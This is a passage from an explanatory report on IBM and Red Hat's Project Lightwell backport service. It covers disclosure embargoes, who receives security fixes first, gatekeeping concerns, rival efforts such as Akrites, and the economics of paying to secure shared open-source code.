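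Lefkowitz objects that the story doesn't explain why anyone would give the software away. He thinks maintainers usually get something back. A well-known library can bring its author a job or consulting clients, and it can lead other programmers to solve problems the way the author prefers. Users send bug reports that teach the author something, and a few become co-developers. On this view, maintainers and users have a lasting relationship, even if its terms are unstated, and each can reasonably expect something of the other. Lefkowitz wants programmers to work out those expectations, but says he isn't yet sure what should happen to people who don't meet them.

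He is right that many maintainers benefit, but that alone doesn't establish any particular duty. Someone who got a job ten years ago thanks to a library doesn't owe a bank a security fix this week. The argument works better for modest duties, such as telling users when a project has stopped fixing flaws so that they can make other plans.

If Hickey is right, a maintainer can close a Lightwell patch unread and Red Hat can go on selling the fix to its customers, without either wronging the other. Lefkowitz's view raises the question of what each side gets. When a bank takes a flaw to the Clearinghouse, Red Hat gets the bank's money and its bug report. The project may later get a patch, which could be worth more to it than the report, but it has no contact with the bank's engineers, who might have become contributors.

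Lefkowitz also criticizes companies that want free support from volunteers, and anyone who profits when their own customers push work onto volunteers. He links the word "profit" to a 2015 post by the programmer Alex Gaynor about Red Hat and the open-source community. The post came out eleven years before Lightwell, so it can't be about Lightwell, but the criticism is still a fair test to apply. When a bank asks Red Hat to repair a ten-year-old version of a library, it is no longer asking a volunteer to do that work. However, reviewing Red Hat's patches gives volunteers some new work. Each time a volunteer accepts a patch, Red Hat has one less fix to maintain alone in the current version of the library, so it saves money through the volunteer's unpaid work.

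## Who gets the fix first

Maintainers can't review a fix until Red Hat sends it to them. A delay matters most when nobody has published the flaw, because people outside Lightwell then have no other fix.

### Why security teams keep flaws secret

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it privately. They agree on a publication date, prepare the fix, and then publish it with the details of the flaw. An embargo is the period of secrecy before that date. Red Hat calls it a "temporary, tactical head start for defenders". Without one, attackers could read about a flaw and exploit it while programmers were still working on a patch.

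Linux distributions have had this kind of head start for many years. A distribution is a complete operating system, such as Red Hat Enterprise Linux or Debian, whose makers package thousands of upstream programs. Most Linux users get their updates from one. If a project published a flaw without warning, every distribution would have to start building and testing its packages that day, and its users would be exposed until it finished.

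Two private mailing lists give distributions advance notice of security flaws. Under Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, an embargo can last at most 14 days, preferably fewer than seven. In 2012 Openwall allowed up to 19 days for flaws reported on a Thursday or Friday, so that publication could fall early in the week, but the current rules don't include that exception. Openwall asks reporters to consider telling the upstream project first. For Linux kernel flaws, reporters must tell the kernel's security team and wait for a fix before writing to the private list. Once a flaw is public, the reporter has to post enough detail for non-members to fix it too.

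Only actively maintained Unix-like operating systems with users outside their own organization can join the lists. An applicant needs at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public, because a slow distribution's users would gain little from early notice. A distribution that only rebuilds another one has to show why it needs that notice. Applicants must also take part in public security discussions, help run the lists, handle encrypted email, accept the rules and find someone to vouch for them. The criteria don't include a fee, and members discuss applications in public.

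Members may use the information only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare cases, to protect their own most essential servers. They can't tell customers or colleagues elsewhere in the company about the flaw, and they can't ship a fix before the agreed date, even without explaining it.

The lists are therefore a good precedent for warning a company like Red Hat early, but not for giving its customers the fix early. If Red Hat's Linux team learned of a flaw through these lists, it couldn't pass the information to the Lightwell team without the reporter's approval. The lists' rules don't cover flaws that a bank reports directly to Lightwell.

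### Conflicting accounts of the order

According to The Stack, Lightwell's fixes go to paying members first and then upstream. The article attributes this to Julio Guijarro, but the order appears only in the reporter's paraphrase, and Guijarro is quoted beside it saying only that "we are fixing code". Gunnar Hellekson and Matt Hicks have also described customers getting fixes first, so Red Hat evidently works in this order at least some of the time.

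Linux Stans says that subscribers won't get fixes early, but partly because it misreads the Cyber Resilience Act.

Some commenters on Slashdot's *IBM, Red Hat Commit $5 Billion To Secure Open Source Supply Chains* defended Lightwell in a different way. After one commenter called it an abuse of open source to sell patches instead of submitting them upstream, others replied that Red Hat would do both, and that subscribers were paying to get backports immediately. One gave the example of a library with a flaw in versions 1 and 2. The project fixes only version 2, so Red Hat repairs version 1 for its subscribers. The flaw and the upstream fix in that example are already public, so subscribers don't learn any secrets, but the example doesn't cover unpublished flaws.

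Descriptions of the Clearinghouse include early access. Rudra writes that the Clearinghouse's customers get notice before issues become public and know when fixes will arrive. SecurityBrief UK describes organizations sharing information under embargo before the wider release of patches. IBM's July announcement says customers can request repairs "under an embargo window," but IBM doesn't say how long the window lasts.

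Two other statements seem to put maintainers first, but neither clearly does. SC Media's *Deloitte joins IBM and Red Hat’s initiative to secure open-source software* (2026) reports that the partnership with Deloitte includes notifying maintainers before public disclosure. Red Hat could do that and still supply customers before notifying maintainers. Máirín Duffy told Open Source Security that "upstream leads the way", but she was explaining why Red Hat tries not to carry its own patches. Red Hat could eventually follow the maintainers' design and still ship its own fix first.

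In a reader comment on the Linux news site LWN, kpfleming (2023), in *McGrath*, says that Red Hat makes fixes for important and critical flaws in private and ships them to its paying Linux customers first, while fixes for less serious flaws generally appear first in the public CentOS Stream. The comment compares two of Red Hat's own products, so it doesn't show that customers got fixes before the original projects did.

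Most of these accounts are compatible if who gets the fix first depends on the flaw. When Red Hat backports a published fix, the upstream project already has it, but a customer who reports an unknown flaw can get a repaired package before the maintainers have a patch. Linux Stans' general claim that nobody gets fixes early is hard to reconcile with what Red Hat's executives have said.

### Early warnings, early fixes and private backports

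A subscriber could have three advantages over everyone else. One is early warning, which is useful even without a patch. If the insurer in the invented example learns that links inside zip files are dangerous, it can stop accepting zip files that day.

An early fix lets the insurer install a repaired version 1.4.2 while the flaw is still secret. The insurer can keep accepting zip files and doesn't need to know how the attack works.

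Both advantages end when the maintainers publish the flaw and release a fixed version 3. But if Red Hat never publishes its backport, only subscribers can get the repaired version 1.4.2. This advantage could last for years, so even a very short embargo wouldn't give the public everything that subscribers have.

Clearinghouse customers appear to get all three. Network subscribers get the private backports, but it's unclear whether they get early fixes. IBM and Red Hat's product page says the Network supplies repairs "as they become available", which could mean before or after publication. FOSS Force writes that a patch for an embargoed flaw would reach Network members through their normal workflow. That suggests members might install some fixes before learning what the fixes are for.

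### An example with dates

Suppose the insurer, a Clearinghouse customer, reports the link flaw to Red Hat on day 1. All the dates here are invented:

- Red Hat delivers a repaired version 1.4.2 on day 5, and the insurer has it running by day 8.
- Red Hat adds the package to Lightwell Network on day 12. A retailer that subscribes to the Network takes ten days to install it.
- The maintainer needs two weeks after hearing about the flaw to release a fixed version 3, and publishes the details the same day.
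- A clinic without a subscription uses version 3 and upgrades a week after the release.

| | Maintainer told on day 1 | Maintainer told on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer has the fix installed | Day 8 | Day 8 |
| Retailer has the fix installed | Day 22 | Day 22 |
| Maintainer releases the fix | Day 15 | Day 44 |
| Clinic has the fix installed | Day 22 | Day 51 |

Telling the maintainer late leaves the clinic vulnerable for 29 more days and doesn't help the insurer, which is safe on day 8 either way.

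The retailer benefits from the delay. If the maintainer learns of the flaw on day 1, the details come out on day 15, and the retailer spends a week running software with a publicly known flaw. If the maintainer learns of it on day 30, the retailer has installed the fix long before the details come out.

A maintainer who is warned late works on the library for a month without knowing about the flaw, and might publish another vulnerable release on day 20. If attacks began that day, the maintainer would have to investigate from scratch, even though Red Hat would have had a fix for two weeks.

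Red Hat could still protect the retailer if it told the maintainer on day 1 and asked them to hold the release until day 22, when the retailer has finished. The clinic would then be safe on day 29 instead of day 51, and the maintainer would have three weeks to check Red Hat's patch for mistakes. Protecting customers is therefore a much stronger reason to delay publication than to delay telling the maintainer.

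Telling the maintainer early carries some risk. A small project may have no private way to receive reports, and a volunteer could reveal the flaw by discussing it on a public bug tracker. But by day 12 Red Hat has made the package available to every Network subscriber, so telling one more person adds little risk.

A second clinic, which uses version 1.4.2 and has no subscription, gets no fix in either case. When the maintainer publishes the flaw, this clinic can stop accepting zip files or write its own backport, but attackers learn about the flaw at the same time.

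### How a repaired package reveals the flaw

A security fix changes the code that contains the flaw. Anyone who has both the old and the repaired package can therefore compare them and often work out what was wrong, even if nobody has published a description of the flaw.

Programmers knew about this problem long before the current AI models. In a 2022 discussion on the oss-sec mailing list, a participant warned that some attackers can infer flaws from the Linux kernel's public code changes while most users are still waiting for updates. Under Openwall's rules, a flaw generally counts as public once its fix is in a public repository, with occasional exceptions, such as when the change doesn't look like a security fix.

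Lightwell's packages would be unusually easy to compare with the unpatched versions. An ordinary new release may contain hundreds of unrelated changes that make the security fix harder to spot. Red Hat says each of its patches contains only the fix, and the package's suffix marks it as a security patch. Subscribers also get the source code, which is much easier to read than the finished package.

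Only subscribers can download these packages, which helps keep the flaw secret. But Lightwell Network accepts any organization, and each one may have many employees who can access the packages. An attacker who broke into one subscriber's systems could find them too. A fix in Lightwell's registry therefore becomes less secret as the number of subscribers grows.

AI shortens the time between seeing a code change and understanding the flaw. Specialists used to have to read unfamiliar code and work out how someone could abuse it, and AI models can now do much of that work. Duffy said that attackers with the same tools as defenders can also generate exploits (working attacks). Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said in a statement quoted by FOSS Force that AI had cut the time between discovery and exploit "from weeks to minutes". His company is a Lightwell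 partner and sells protection against such attacks, and his statement includes no data.

An attacker's exact speed matters less when the gap is long. In the example, the package reaches the Network on day 12. The clinic is then vulnerable for another ten days if the maintainer hears about the flaw on day 1, or another 39 days if the maintainer hears on day 30. An attacker has plenty of time in 39 days, even if Arora's "minutes" are really days.

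### How long others should have to wait

The best reason for a delay is that some systems are both important and slow to change. If attackers got into a bank's payment system, people who had never heard of Lightwell could lose access to their money. The bank has to test even a small patch, and publishing the flaw during those tests could expose the bank to attack. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, similarly argues that enterprises often need fixes before the community's own process has finished, but don't want to hoard them.

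AI strengthens this argument, because if attackers can quickly turn published details into an attack, a bank has less time to install the patch. But AI also makes the flaw harder to keep secret before publication, since researchers with the same tools often find the same flaws, and attackers could find them too. Rudra cites a Red Hat figure that attacks on known flaws arrive, on average, a week before a patch exists. The average presumably covers only flaws that attackers used, but it shows that secrecy sometimes fails.

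Non-subscribers also run important systems. A hospital or a town's water company may use the same library but be unable to afford Lightwell, so giving subscribers priority protects critical systems only when their owners have paid.

The Stack reports that Red Hat wants to balance customers' need for time against the risk of attacks, while meeting regulators' demands. Ashesh Badani said the company was in "active conversations" about how much faster customers could install patches. If Red Hat waited for customers as slow as the one in Hellekson's example, non-subscribers could remain vulnerable for most of a year.

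A fixed limit would prevent this. Customers that couldn't meet it might still protect themselves through virtual patching, which Palo Alto Networks brings to the partnership. It is meant to block attacks at the network level before the customer has repaired the software. If it works well, customers need less time before publication.

Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, a post on Red Hat's blog, that disclosure still needs a process based on human judgment and trust, despite AI's speed. That is a good reason not to publish every flaw the moment a model finds it. But maintainers and non-subscribers would trust the process more easily if they knew how long it could take.

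### What Red Hat hasn't disclosed

IBM and Red Hat have published no maximum embargo length for Lightwell, no rule for when maintainers hear about a flaw, and no limits on how members may use early information. The Clearinghouse contracts may cover all of this, but they aren't public.

Red Hat's general policies give some idea of what to expect. In its disclosure policy and its post explaining embargoes, Red Hat says it prefers embargoes of less than 30 days, but in its separate embargo policy it says it prefers less than 45. None of these pages mentions Lightwell, though the disclosure policy applies to all Red Hat products and services, which would seem to include it.

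An embargo set in days would also need a starting point. According to a proposed addition to the Linux kernel's documentation, in the code-review archive Patchew, embargoes on the distributions' list start with the first message, whereas the kernel security team's occasional embargoes start when a fix is available. If Red Hat took three weeks to write a patch and then started a 30-day embargo, the maintainer could wait 51 days to hear about the flaw.

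The rules on telling maintainers are just as loose. Red Hat's post on embargoes lists the "relevant upstream community" among the trusted parties who know about a flaw before publication, which implies that maintainers should be told during the embargo, though not necessarily at its start. The disclosure policy says only that Red Hat will help coordinate with upstream projects "as needed and requested". For Lightwell itself, Red Hat promises "responsible upstream disclosure" in its May announcement and says in its coverage policy that it will submit fixes, but it gives no deadline in either.

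Red Hat also hasn't explained which Clearinghouse customers learn about a flaw that another customer reports. Its disclosure policy treats embargoed reports as TLP:RED, the strictest label in a common system for sharing sensitive information, which normally limits a report to the people who received it. If that applied to the Clearinghouse, Red Hat couldn't tell one customer about another's report. But Rudra's description of early notice and the "anonymized request visibility" on the product page suggest that customers share some information. An older version of Red Hat's embargo policy allowed sharing with a third party if the source agreed. Red Hat could ask for that agreement in advance in its Clearinghouse contracts.

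It's also unclear what customers may do with an early warning. A bank might want to warn a software supplier that uses the affected library, or tell the maintainer directly. Its traders might want to bet against a company that depends on the library. Openwall's members may use early information only for repairs, and they must report and investigate any leak. Red Hat could publish similar rules for Clearinghouse customers without revealing any flaws.

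No public rule covers attacks that begin during a Lightwell embargo. Red Hat generally discloses a flaw immediately if information about it leaks. Applying that practice to Lightwell would let non-subscribers take precautions even if the maintainer had no fix ready.

Once a flaw is public, Red Hat could safely publish the dates when it received the report, told the maintainer, and delivered the first fixed package. Comparing those dates with the upstream release date would show how long non-subscribers waited.

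## Whether Lightwell is a gatekeeper for open-source software

One reason to ask whether Lightwell is a gatekeeper is that Red Hat controls when other people learn about a flaw. Commentators raised the question within days of the May announcement, but they were worried about different things.

### What commentators have said

Heather Meeker, a technology licensing lawyer, argues in *IBM’s $5 Billion Bet on Open Source Security* (2026) that the point of open source is that no single company controls it, while IBM is asking companies to trust its judgment about what is safe. She expects customers to come to depend on "IBM's blessing before deploying fixes" and warns that the service could become a "monopolistic chokepoint". But she thinks a gatekeeper may be a "necessary evil", because attacks could otherwise drive companies to proprietary software.

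The "necessary evil" argument is weaker than the warning. Meeker herself cites a Black Duck finding that 98% of the applications it audited contain open-source components, so a company that switched to proprietary software would mostly get the same libraries inside someone else's product. Its more realistic alternatives to Lightwell are upgrading, paying a different supplier or living with the flaws. Meeker more helpfully suggests two tests for telling a chokepoint from a useful service: how openly IBM works, and whether it faces serious competitors.

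Ashley foresees open-source software splitting into a trusted commercial tier for subscribers and an unsupported tier for everyone else. Futurum discloses business ties to the companies in the article, though Ashley owns no shares in them. Those ties are a better reason to doubt praise of the companies than criticism, so they don't count against Ashley's warning.

Calling the free tier "unsupported" overstates the difference, because volunteers and free Linux distributions support a lot of software that nobody pays for. Fixes that Red Hat gets accepted upstream would also improve the free tier. But the difference is real for old versions, where subscribers can get a fix and other users often can't.

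*IBM and Red Hat’s Project Lightwell*, from theCUBE Research, is more favorable. It says the service could strengthen open source, but that IBM and Red Hat must offer customers something valuable "without appearing to privatize open source security". It also raises two questions that matter more than appearances: whether small firms and community projects will get the same fixes, and who is liable if an approved patch makes an application unstable.

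These writers worry about four powers: blocking access to code, choosing which flaws to fix, controlling early information, and becoming the supplier that auditors expect companies to use. Lightwell has only some of these powers.

### Access to the code

Lightwell doesn't stop anyone from downloading open-source software. The original packages are still on Maven Central and PyPI under the same licenses. Red Hat runs neither registry and can withhold only its own repaired builds.

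A customer could still make Lightwell a gatekeeper inside its own company. Many large organizations let build tools download packages only from approved servers. If a bank approved Lightwell's registry and blocked the public ones, its programmers would need an exception to use anything outside Red Hat's catalog. The restriction would be the bank's decision, but Red Hat would in effect be choosing the bank's libraries.

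Few banks could do this today, because Lightwell had about 8,000 package versions in August and Maven Central has many millions. It would become more practical if Red Hat reached its goal of millions of repaired packages.

### The choice of what to fix

Red Hat has much more power over which flaws Lightwell repairs. Before sales began, Badani told The Stack that Lightwell would probably have a "read-only" tier for customers who just wanted patches and a premium tier for those who wanted a say in which packages it included. The Stack reported that premium places might be limited and that industry bodies could take some of them.

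The product that went on sale is similar in that Red Hat approves Clearinghouse customers' requests. At the prices Hicks gave CRN, the right to make requests costs about $4 million more per account than access to the results.

Suppose twenty banks in the Clearinghouse want repairs to a payments library, while a chain of clinics on the Network needs one to a medical imaging library. Red Hat would have good commercial reasons to do the banks' work first. The clinics could still ask the maintainers for help or write their own fix, so they would be no worse off than without Lightwell, but they would be paying for a catalog that reflects other customers' priorities.

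The same priorities affect the public, since the fixes Red Hat sends upstream will mostly be for libraries its customers run. Duffy told Poireault that the service's mission is to meet the needs of Red Hat's enterprise customers. That is normal for a product, but it means Lightwell can't replace a program that chooses libraries by their importance to the public.

### Early information

Red Hat's early knowledge of flaws has the most direct effect on outsiders, because a clinic can't take precautions against a flaw it doesn't know about. Analysts at theCUBE Research worry that IBM and Red Hat could become a "privileged conduit for vulnerability intelligence".

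Lightwell already has a privileged position, but it isn't the only way for flaws to reach maintainers. Anthropic has thousands of unpublished findings from Project Glasswing, and several industry groups also collect reports of flaws. In July the US government announced Gold Eagle, which is meant to produce a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. A bank that finds a flaw could also tell the maintainers itself, unless its contract with Red Hat prevents that.

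Competition normally weakens a gatekeeper, but here it also raises the risk of leaks. IBM, Red Hat and the other founders of the Akrites coalition point out in their open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, that each additional party holding an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely. If there were five private clearinghouses instead of one, Red Hat would have less control, but the clinic would be outside all five and more exposed to leaks.

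### What auditors expect

A company can need a product that no law requires. SAP, for example, supports its HANA database only on Red Hat and SUSE versions of Linux, so a business that wants support has to use one of them, even if a free version of Linux would run the database just as well.

Pressure to buy Lightwell could come from auditors, insurers and large customers. Once most banks can show signed packages and a statement from Red Hat that a flaw is fixed, an auditor may ask why another bank can't. That bank's own backport might be just as good, but its staff would have to justify it every year, and buying Lightwell could be easier.

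Thomas's early promise of a stamp of approval encourages this way of thinking, but others at Red Hat seem warier. According to The Stack, the company isn't entirely comfortable with people seeing Lightwell as insurance or as a way to reassure regulators. There is no sign yet that a regulator or major auditor expects companies to buy it, though it has been on sale for only five months. This power is only a possibility for now, but it would be hard to undo because it would depend on the habits of many separate auditors.

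### What a customer loses by leaving

Customers who leave get no more fixes and may lose access to the packages they already use. Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples cancels its subscription while it is using version 1.4.2.rhlw-00002 of the unpacking library, in which Red Hat has fixed both the file-name flaw and the link flaw. It has four options:

| What the insurer does | Effect on security | Work involved |
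|---|---|---|
| Keeps its saved copy of the repaired package | Both flaws stay fixed, but new ones don't get fixed | Saving the package and its source code before leaving |
| Goes back to the public version 1.4.2 | Both flaws return | Changing the version number |
| Upgrades to version 3 | Fixes the flaws that the maintainers have fixed | Rewriting the code that uses the library |
| Buys a repaired 1.4.2 from another supplier | Depends on which flaws that supplier has fixed | Changing the version number and retesting |

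Going back to the public package is the easiest option but also the most dangerous. The application will build and run normally, so the flaws may return unnoticed.

Upgrading is the lasting solution, but it requires the work that the insurer bought Lightwell to avoid. That work grows each year, as version 3 is followed by version 4 and then version 5.

The insurer is most dependent on Red Hat if the maintainers haven't fixed the link flaw, because version 3 is then vulnerable too and Lightwell may be the only source of a fix. Getting fixes accepted upstream therefore makes it easier for customers to leave, and it also protects the public. Customers that want to be able to leave should ask Red Hat which of the fixes they use have no upstream equivalent.

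Changing suppliers is probably cheaper than upgrading everything. A hypothetical bank with 300 applications might need two days to retest each one with another company's packages. At $1,000 a day, those 600 days of work would cost $600,000, which is less than the yearly price Hicks gave for the Network. This assumes that the new supplier covers the same versions and flaws. For each missing fix, the bank would have to upgrade or write its own backport. The new supplier may also have fixed a flaw differently, for example by rejecting a whole zip file where Red Hat's patch skips one link.

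The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires European banks to have exit plans for technology services that support critical functions, and to consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier. Lightwell could well count as such a service for a bank that uses it in its payment systems.

Ashley suggests that AI might reduce the need for a central intermediary. If a bank's own AI agents could write and test backports, it could leave Lightwell whenever the price rose too far. But the bank would still need people who could spot a plausible patch that doesn't work, and much of what Lightwell offers is a way to share the cost of those people with other companies.

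### Commercial rivals

TuxCare sells the most similar service. It grew out of CloudLinux, the company that started AlmaLinux. Its service covers old programming languages and libraries as well as operating systems, so a customer that wants to stay on old code could reasonably ask both TuxCare and Red Hat for a quote.

HeroDevs is more specialized. It sells "Never-Ending Support" for versions of particular projects that their maintainers no longer support, including AngularJS and Vue 2, two frameworks for building websites. This suits a company stuck on one well-known framework, but a bank with thousands of libraries would find that many of them are not covered.

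Chainguard mostly takes a different approach and is best known for frequently rebuilding software from recent source code, so that customers run versions with few known flaws. This works well for companies that can upgrade regularly, but it is harder to serve applications pinned to specific versions this way.

Chainguard also leads Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies that began in June. According to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026), Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 patches for 500 open-source projects. Athena removes duplicate findings and sends reports to maintainers in batches. It plans to rebuild affected projects as hardened versions before the flaws become public, which raises the same questions about early access as Lightwell does.

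So Lightwell passes Meeker's competition test for now, but it does less well on openness because Red Hat has published little about the 400 flaws. Its rivals aren't necessarily more open, since they also sell repaired packages to subscribers.

Competition may not last, because this business favors large suppliers. Writing a backport costs about the same for one customer as for a hundred, so a supplier with more customers can charge each of them less or cover more packages. Badani told The Stack that he expects "a shakeout" that leaves two or three groups.

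### How Akrites works

Akrites is the main nonprofit alternative. The Linux Foundation (2026), which supports many large open-source projects, announced it on 25 June with 19 organizations, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Red Hat.

Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that Akrites members choose one of three fee tiers and each contribute one to ten engineers. With about 20 founding members, that makes 20 to 200 engineers. IBM and Red Hat say they have committed more than 20,000 engineers to Lightwell, though that probably includes many who also do other work.

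Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation is Akrites' chief technology officer. A shared incident response team handles each flaw in four steps:

1. It takes in the report.
2. It checks that the flaw is real and that nobody has already reported it.
3. It prepares a fix.
4. It coordinates publication with the people who need to install the fix.

Francis Perron, who directs the team, wrote in an August mailing-list message, *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026), that Akrites will by default have a patch ready before disclosing a flaw, rather than simply forwarding findings to projects. It will also try to involve maintainers early in writing the fix. The private lists for Linux distributions are involved only at the fourth step, when there is a fix to prepare and test.

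If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" and give everyone fixes for the latest version. Red Hat makes no such promise for abandoned projects. But Akrites' promise doesn't cover old versions, so an insurer that can't upgrade from version 1.4.2 would still need to buy or write a backport.

Akrites might also become a gatekeeper. Attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from a published fix, so its founders want to measure success by how many systems have the patch. They have promised to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can exploit the flaws. If that means supplying some operators before publication, Akrites will have to decide who counts as critical. A hospital might do better under that system than under Lightwell's, where early access depends on payment, but a small business might not.

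Jonathan Corbet, who edits LWN, doubts that this much secrecy makes sense. He argues that flaws AI models can find aren't really secret, and that treating them as secret may delay the fixes. Someone replied to his post that after the easy flaws are gone, finding more takes a person who knows the project well and can guide the model. The duplicate reports on the Linux security list support Corbet's argument for flaws that current models find easily, but a flaw that takes an expert to find may stay hidden long enough for an embargo to help.

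In August, Robinson expected Akrites to start taking automated reports in September. The team was adapting VINCE, a system developed at Carnegie Mellon University for coordinating flaw reports, and adding AI tools to remove duplicates and write patches. Robinson had already received thousands of reports and estimated that 30% were duplicates. Experts from the member companies were going to test the platform's security before the launch. Akrites plans to release the finished platform as open source.

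Public confirmation that the platform opened on time is hard to find, and so are figures for the fixes it has produced. It is too early to say whether Akrites can do at scale what its founders have described.

### Why IBM and Red Hat belong to both

Akrites and Lightwell are less opposed than they look. Akrites is meant to get the newest version of a library fixed, and Red Hat can then adapt that fix for the older versions its customers run. If Akrites gets the link flaw fixed in version 3, Red Hat can still repair version 1.4.2 and sell that fix.

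The companies present their membership as serving the public good. Jamie Thomas of IBM said in the launch announcement that the risk had become too large for any one organization, and Chris Wright said that Red Hat's role was to strengthen the upstream ecosystem. Red Hat also lists Lightwell alongside the shared efforts it has joined, describing it as its project with IBM to deliver verified fixes.

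They also have a commercial reason, because every sound fix from Akrites saves Red Hat work. This isn't a criticism, since Red Hat contributes to the work and anyone else may use the results.

But membership could cause a conflict of interest. A Red Hat engineer who works on a secret flaw for Akrites will know about it before most people. Members of the distributions' lists can't ship a fix before the agreed date, but Akrites hasn't said in its open letter or launch announcement whether a member may repair its own customers' software early. Chainguard and Sonatype are also members that sell security products, so Akrites needs a clear rule for all of them.

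Some of the banks that helped design Lightwell are also helping to build alternatives, which limits its power over them as customers. JPMorganChase and Citi are founding members of Akrites, and JPMorganChase and BNY have worked with Chainguard on Athena.

### A bank-led alternative for old versions

The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) would compete with Lightwell more directly. It comes from FINOS, the Linux Foundation's group for the financial industry. When it announced OSERA, the Linux Foundation warned that separate repair efforts could create "new lock-ins and systemic concentration risks", and said vendors should be "partners, not gatekeepers".

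Under the plan, the alliance would hire vendors to write backports and hold them to agreed service levels. It wants customers to be able to check and use a fix no matter who wrote it. If auditors accepted fixes on that basis, no single supplier could become the one they expect customers to use. Red Hat could presumably apply to be one of the vendors.

The alliance intends to maintain each backport for only 12 or 24 months. That would encourage banks to upgrade, but it wouldn't suit an application that has used the same library for ten years.

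| | What it repairs | Who gets the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | Current and old versions | Subscribers, and the public when a project accepts and releases the fix |
| TuxCare | Old operating systems, languages and libraries | Subscribers |
| HeroDevs | Old versions of selected projects | Subscribers |
| Akrites | The latest version | Everyone, though some critical operators may get help first |
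| OSERA (planned) | Old versions, for 12 or 24 months | Financial firms at least, through shared standards |

### When attackers compromise a trusted supplier

On 29 May 2026, the day after IBM and Red Hat announced Lightwell, attackers used a hijacked account to add malicious code to packages that Red Hat maintains. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), they had hijacked the account through an infected code editor add-on, and they published malicious versions of 32 packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. The malware, called Miasma, stole passwords and access keys and tried to spread to other packages.

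Red Hat disclosed the attack on 1 June, removed the malicious versions and closed the incident on 17 June. It says the packages were parts of the website customers use to manage its cloud products, that no released product contained the malicious code, and that customers didn't need to do anything.

The security company Snyk (2026) was more worried. It said the affected packages had about 80,000 weekly downloads in total, so the danger went well beyond Red Hat's own systems. Build tools often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of people at risk was probably much smaller. Red Hat said it didn't expect customers to use these packages directly, but some people may have. Microsoft (2026) advised organizations to check for affected versions and replace any passwords and keys that might have been exposed.

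The attack didn't involve Lightwell, which wasn't on sale yet. It is relevant because the malicious packages had genuine signatures. According to Microsoft, the attackers published them through Red Hat's normal automated release process, which signed them. The signatures correctly showed where the packages came from, but the source code was already malicious.

Lightwell's build protections would have the same limit if someone slipped bad code into a repair before Red Hat built it. The main defense is to have another person check every change before it's built. Red Hat says people validate its AI-generated patches, but it hasn't published how many people must approve each patch or whether someone could bypass the check with a single stolen account.

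Java offers some extra protection. The Miasma packages ran their malicious code as soon as npm installed them, whereas Maven only downloads a Java library, so malicious code inside it wouldn't run until the customer tested or used the application. That delay could give Red Hat time to withdraw the package, but it wouldn't help a customer that installed it before anyone noticed.

Lightwell could also replace frequent small risks with a rare large one. Meeker cites Sonatype's count of more than 450,000 malicious open-source packages in 2025, and a customer that took every package from Red Hat would avoid most attacks from such packages. But a malicious package in Lightwell's registry could reach many large banks at once. An individual bank might reasonably accept that risk, but a financial regulator might not, because several banks could fail on the same day. Most customers will face both kinds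 of risk for years, because they will still get many packages from public registries.

Microsoft recommends using known good versions and avoiding automatic upgrades until someone has checked the new ones. That conflicts with the automatic merging in Red Hat's demonstration. Customers could install urgent fixes immediately and hold the others for a few days. They could also compare Red Hat's source code with the public version. The patches should be short, so code that collects passwords would be hard to hide in them. Customers could then build the package for their most important applications themselves from the source they checked, in case Red Hat's finished package contains something the source doesn't.

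## Who pays to secure shared code

Writing a fix, checking it and building the repaired package all cost money, but once a fix is public, anyone can use it for free. Every company that depends on a library therefore wants it repaired but would rather someone else paid, which economists call the free-rider problem.

Suppose a public fix for the link flaw in the unpacking library costs $6,000, and 100 firms run the newest version. Any of them would gladly pay an equal share of $60 to keep attackers out. But a firm that pays nothing gets the same fix as long as the others pay for it. If enough firms wait for each other to pay, the library stays vulnerable until a maintainer fixes it for free.

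Stenberg took the lack of new support contracts during curl's July pause as a sign that companies weren't worried, but it could also mean they were waiting for someone else to pay.

### Why maintainers can't simply charge

Laurie Voss, who spent five years at the JavaScript registry npm and blogs as Seldo, argues in *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to* (Seldo, 2026) that a project can't stop free riders by changing its license to make companies pay, because somebody copies the last free version and keeps developing it. The database company Redis dropped its open-source license in March 2024. The big cloud providers backed a free fork, Valkey, within about a week, and Redis went back to an open-source license in May 2025. Elastic, which makes a search engine, dropped its open-source license in 2021 and went back to one in 2024.

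Voss's third example, HashiCorp, is less convincing. After HashiCorp changed the license of its infrastructure tool Terraform in 2023, the tool gained a free rival, a fork called OpenTofu. But IBM then bought HashiCorp, and IBM's finance chief told investors in July 2026 that HashiCorp had just had another record quarter for bookings, according to Benzinga's *Transcript* of the call. This shows that a company can survive a fork, but not that the new license worked, because HashiCorp sells other products too.

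A volunteer who maintains a small Java library has much less bargaining power than any of these companies. If the volunteer started charging for new versions, a bank could keep using the last free one, and it probably planned to do that anyway.

### What a subscription can hold back

Red Hat can't charge for a fix that the maintainers have released to everyone, so Lightwell sells things it can withhold from non-subscribers, mainly backports. Subscribers also pay for tests, signatures and records they can show an auditor, and Clearinghouse customers pay for priority.

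IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, explained on the July call why companies want backports. He said open-source projects are good at fixing their latest version and perhaps the one before, but they work in six-month release cycles, while a company may run an application for seven to ten years. The application could end up 14 to 20 releases behind.

A company that can't upgrade from an older version can't use the free fix for the newest one, so Red Hat loses little business by sending fixes upstream. Red Hat has less reason to publish its backports, the fixes adapted for older versions, because those are what the company is paying for.

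Reserving the backport for subscribers gets someone to pay for writing it, but it also shuts out people whom Red Hat could serve for almost nothing once the package exists. The clinic on version 1.4.2 would benefit as much as a bank does, but it can't afford a subscription. IBM's free program for universities and charities reaches some users in this position, but not small companies.

### What sharing a backport saves

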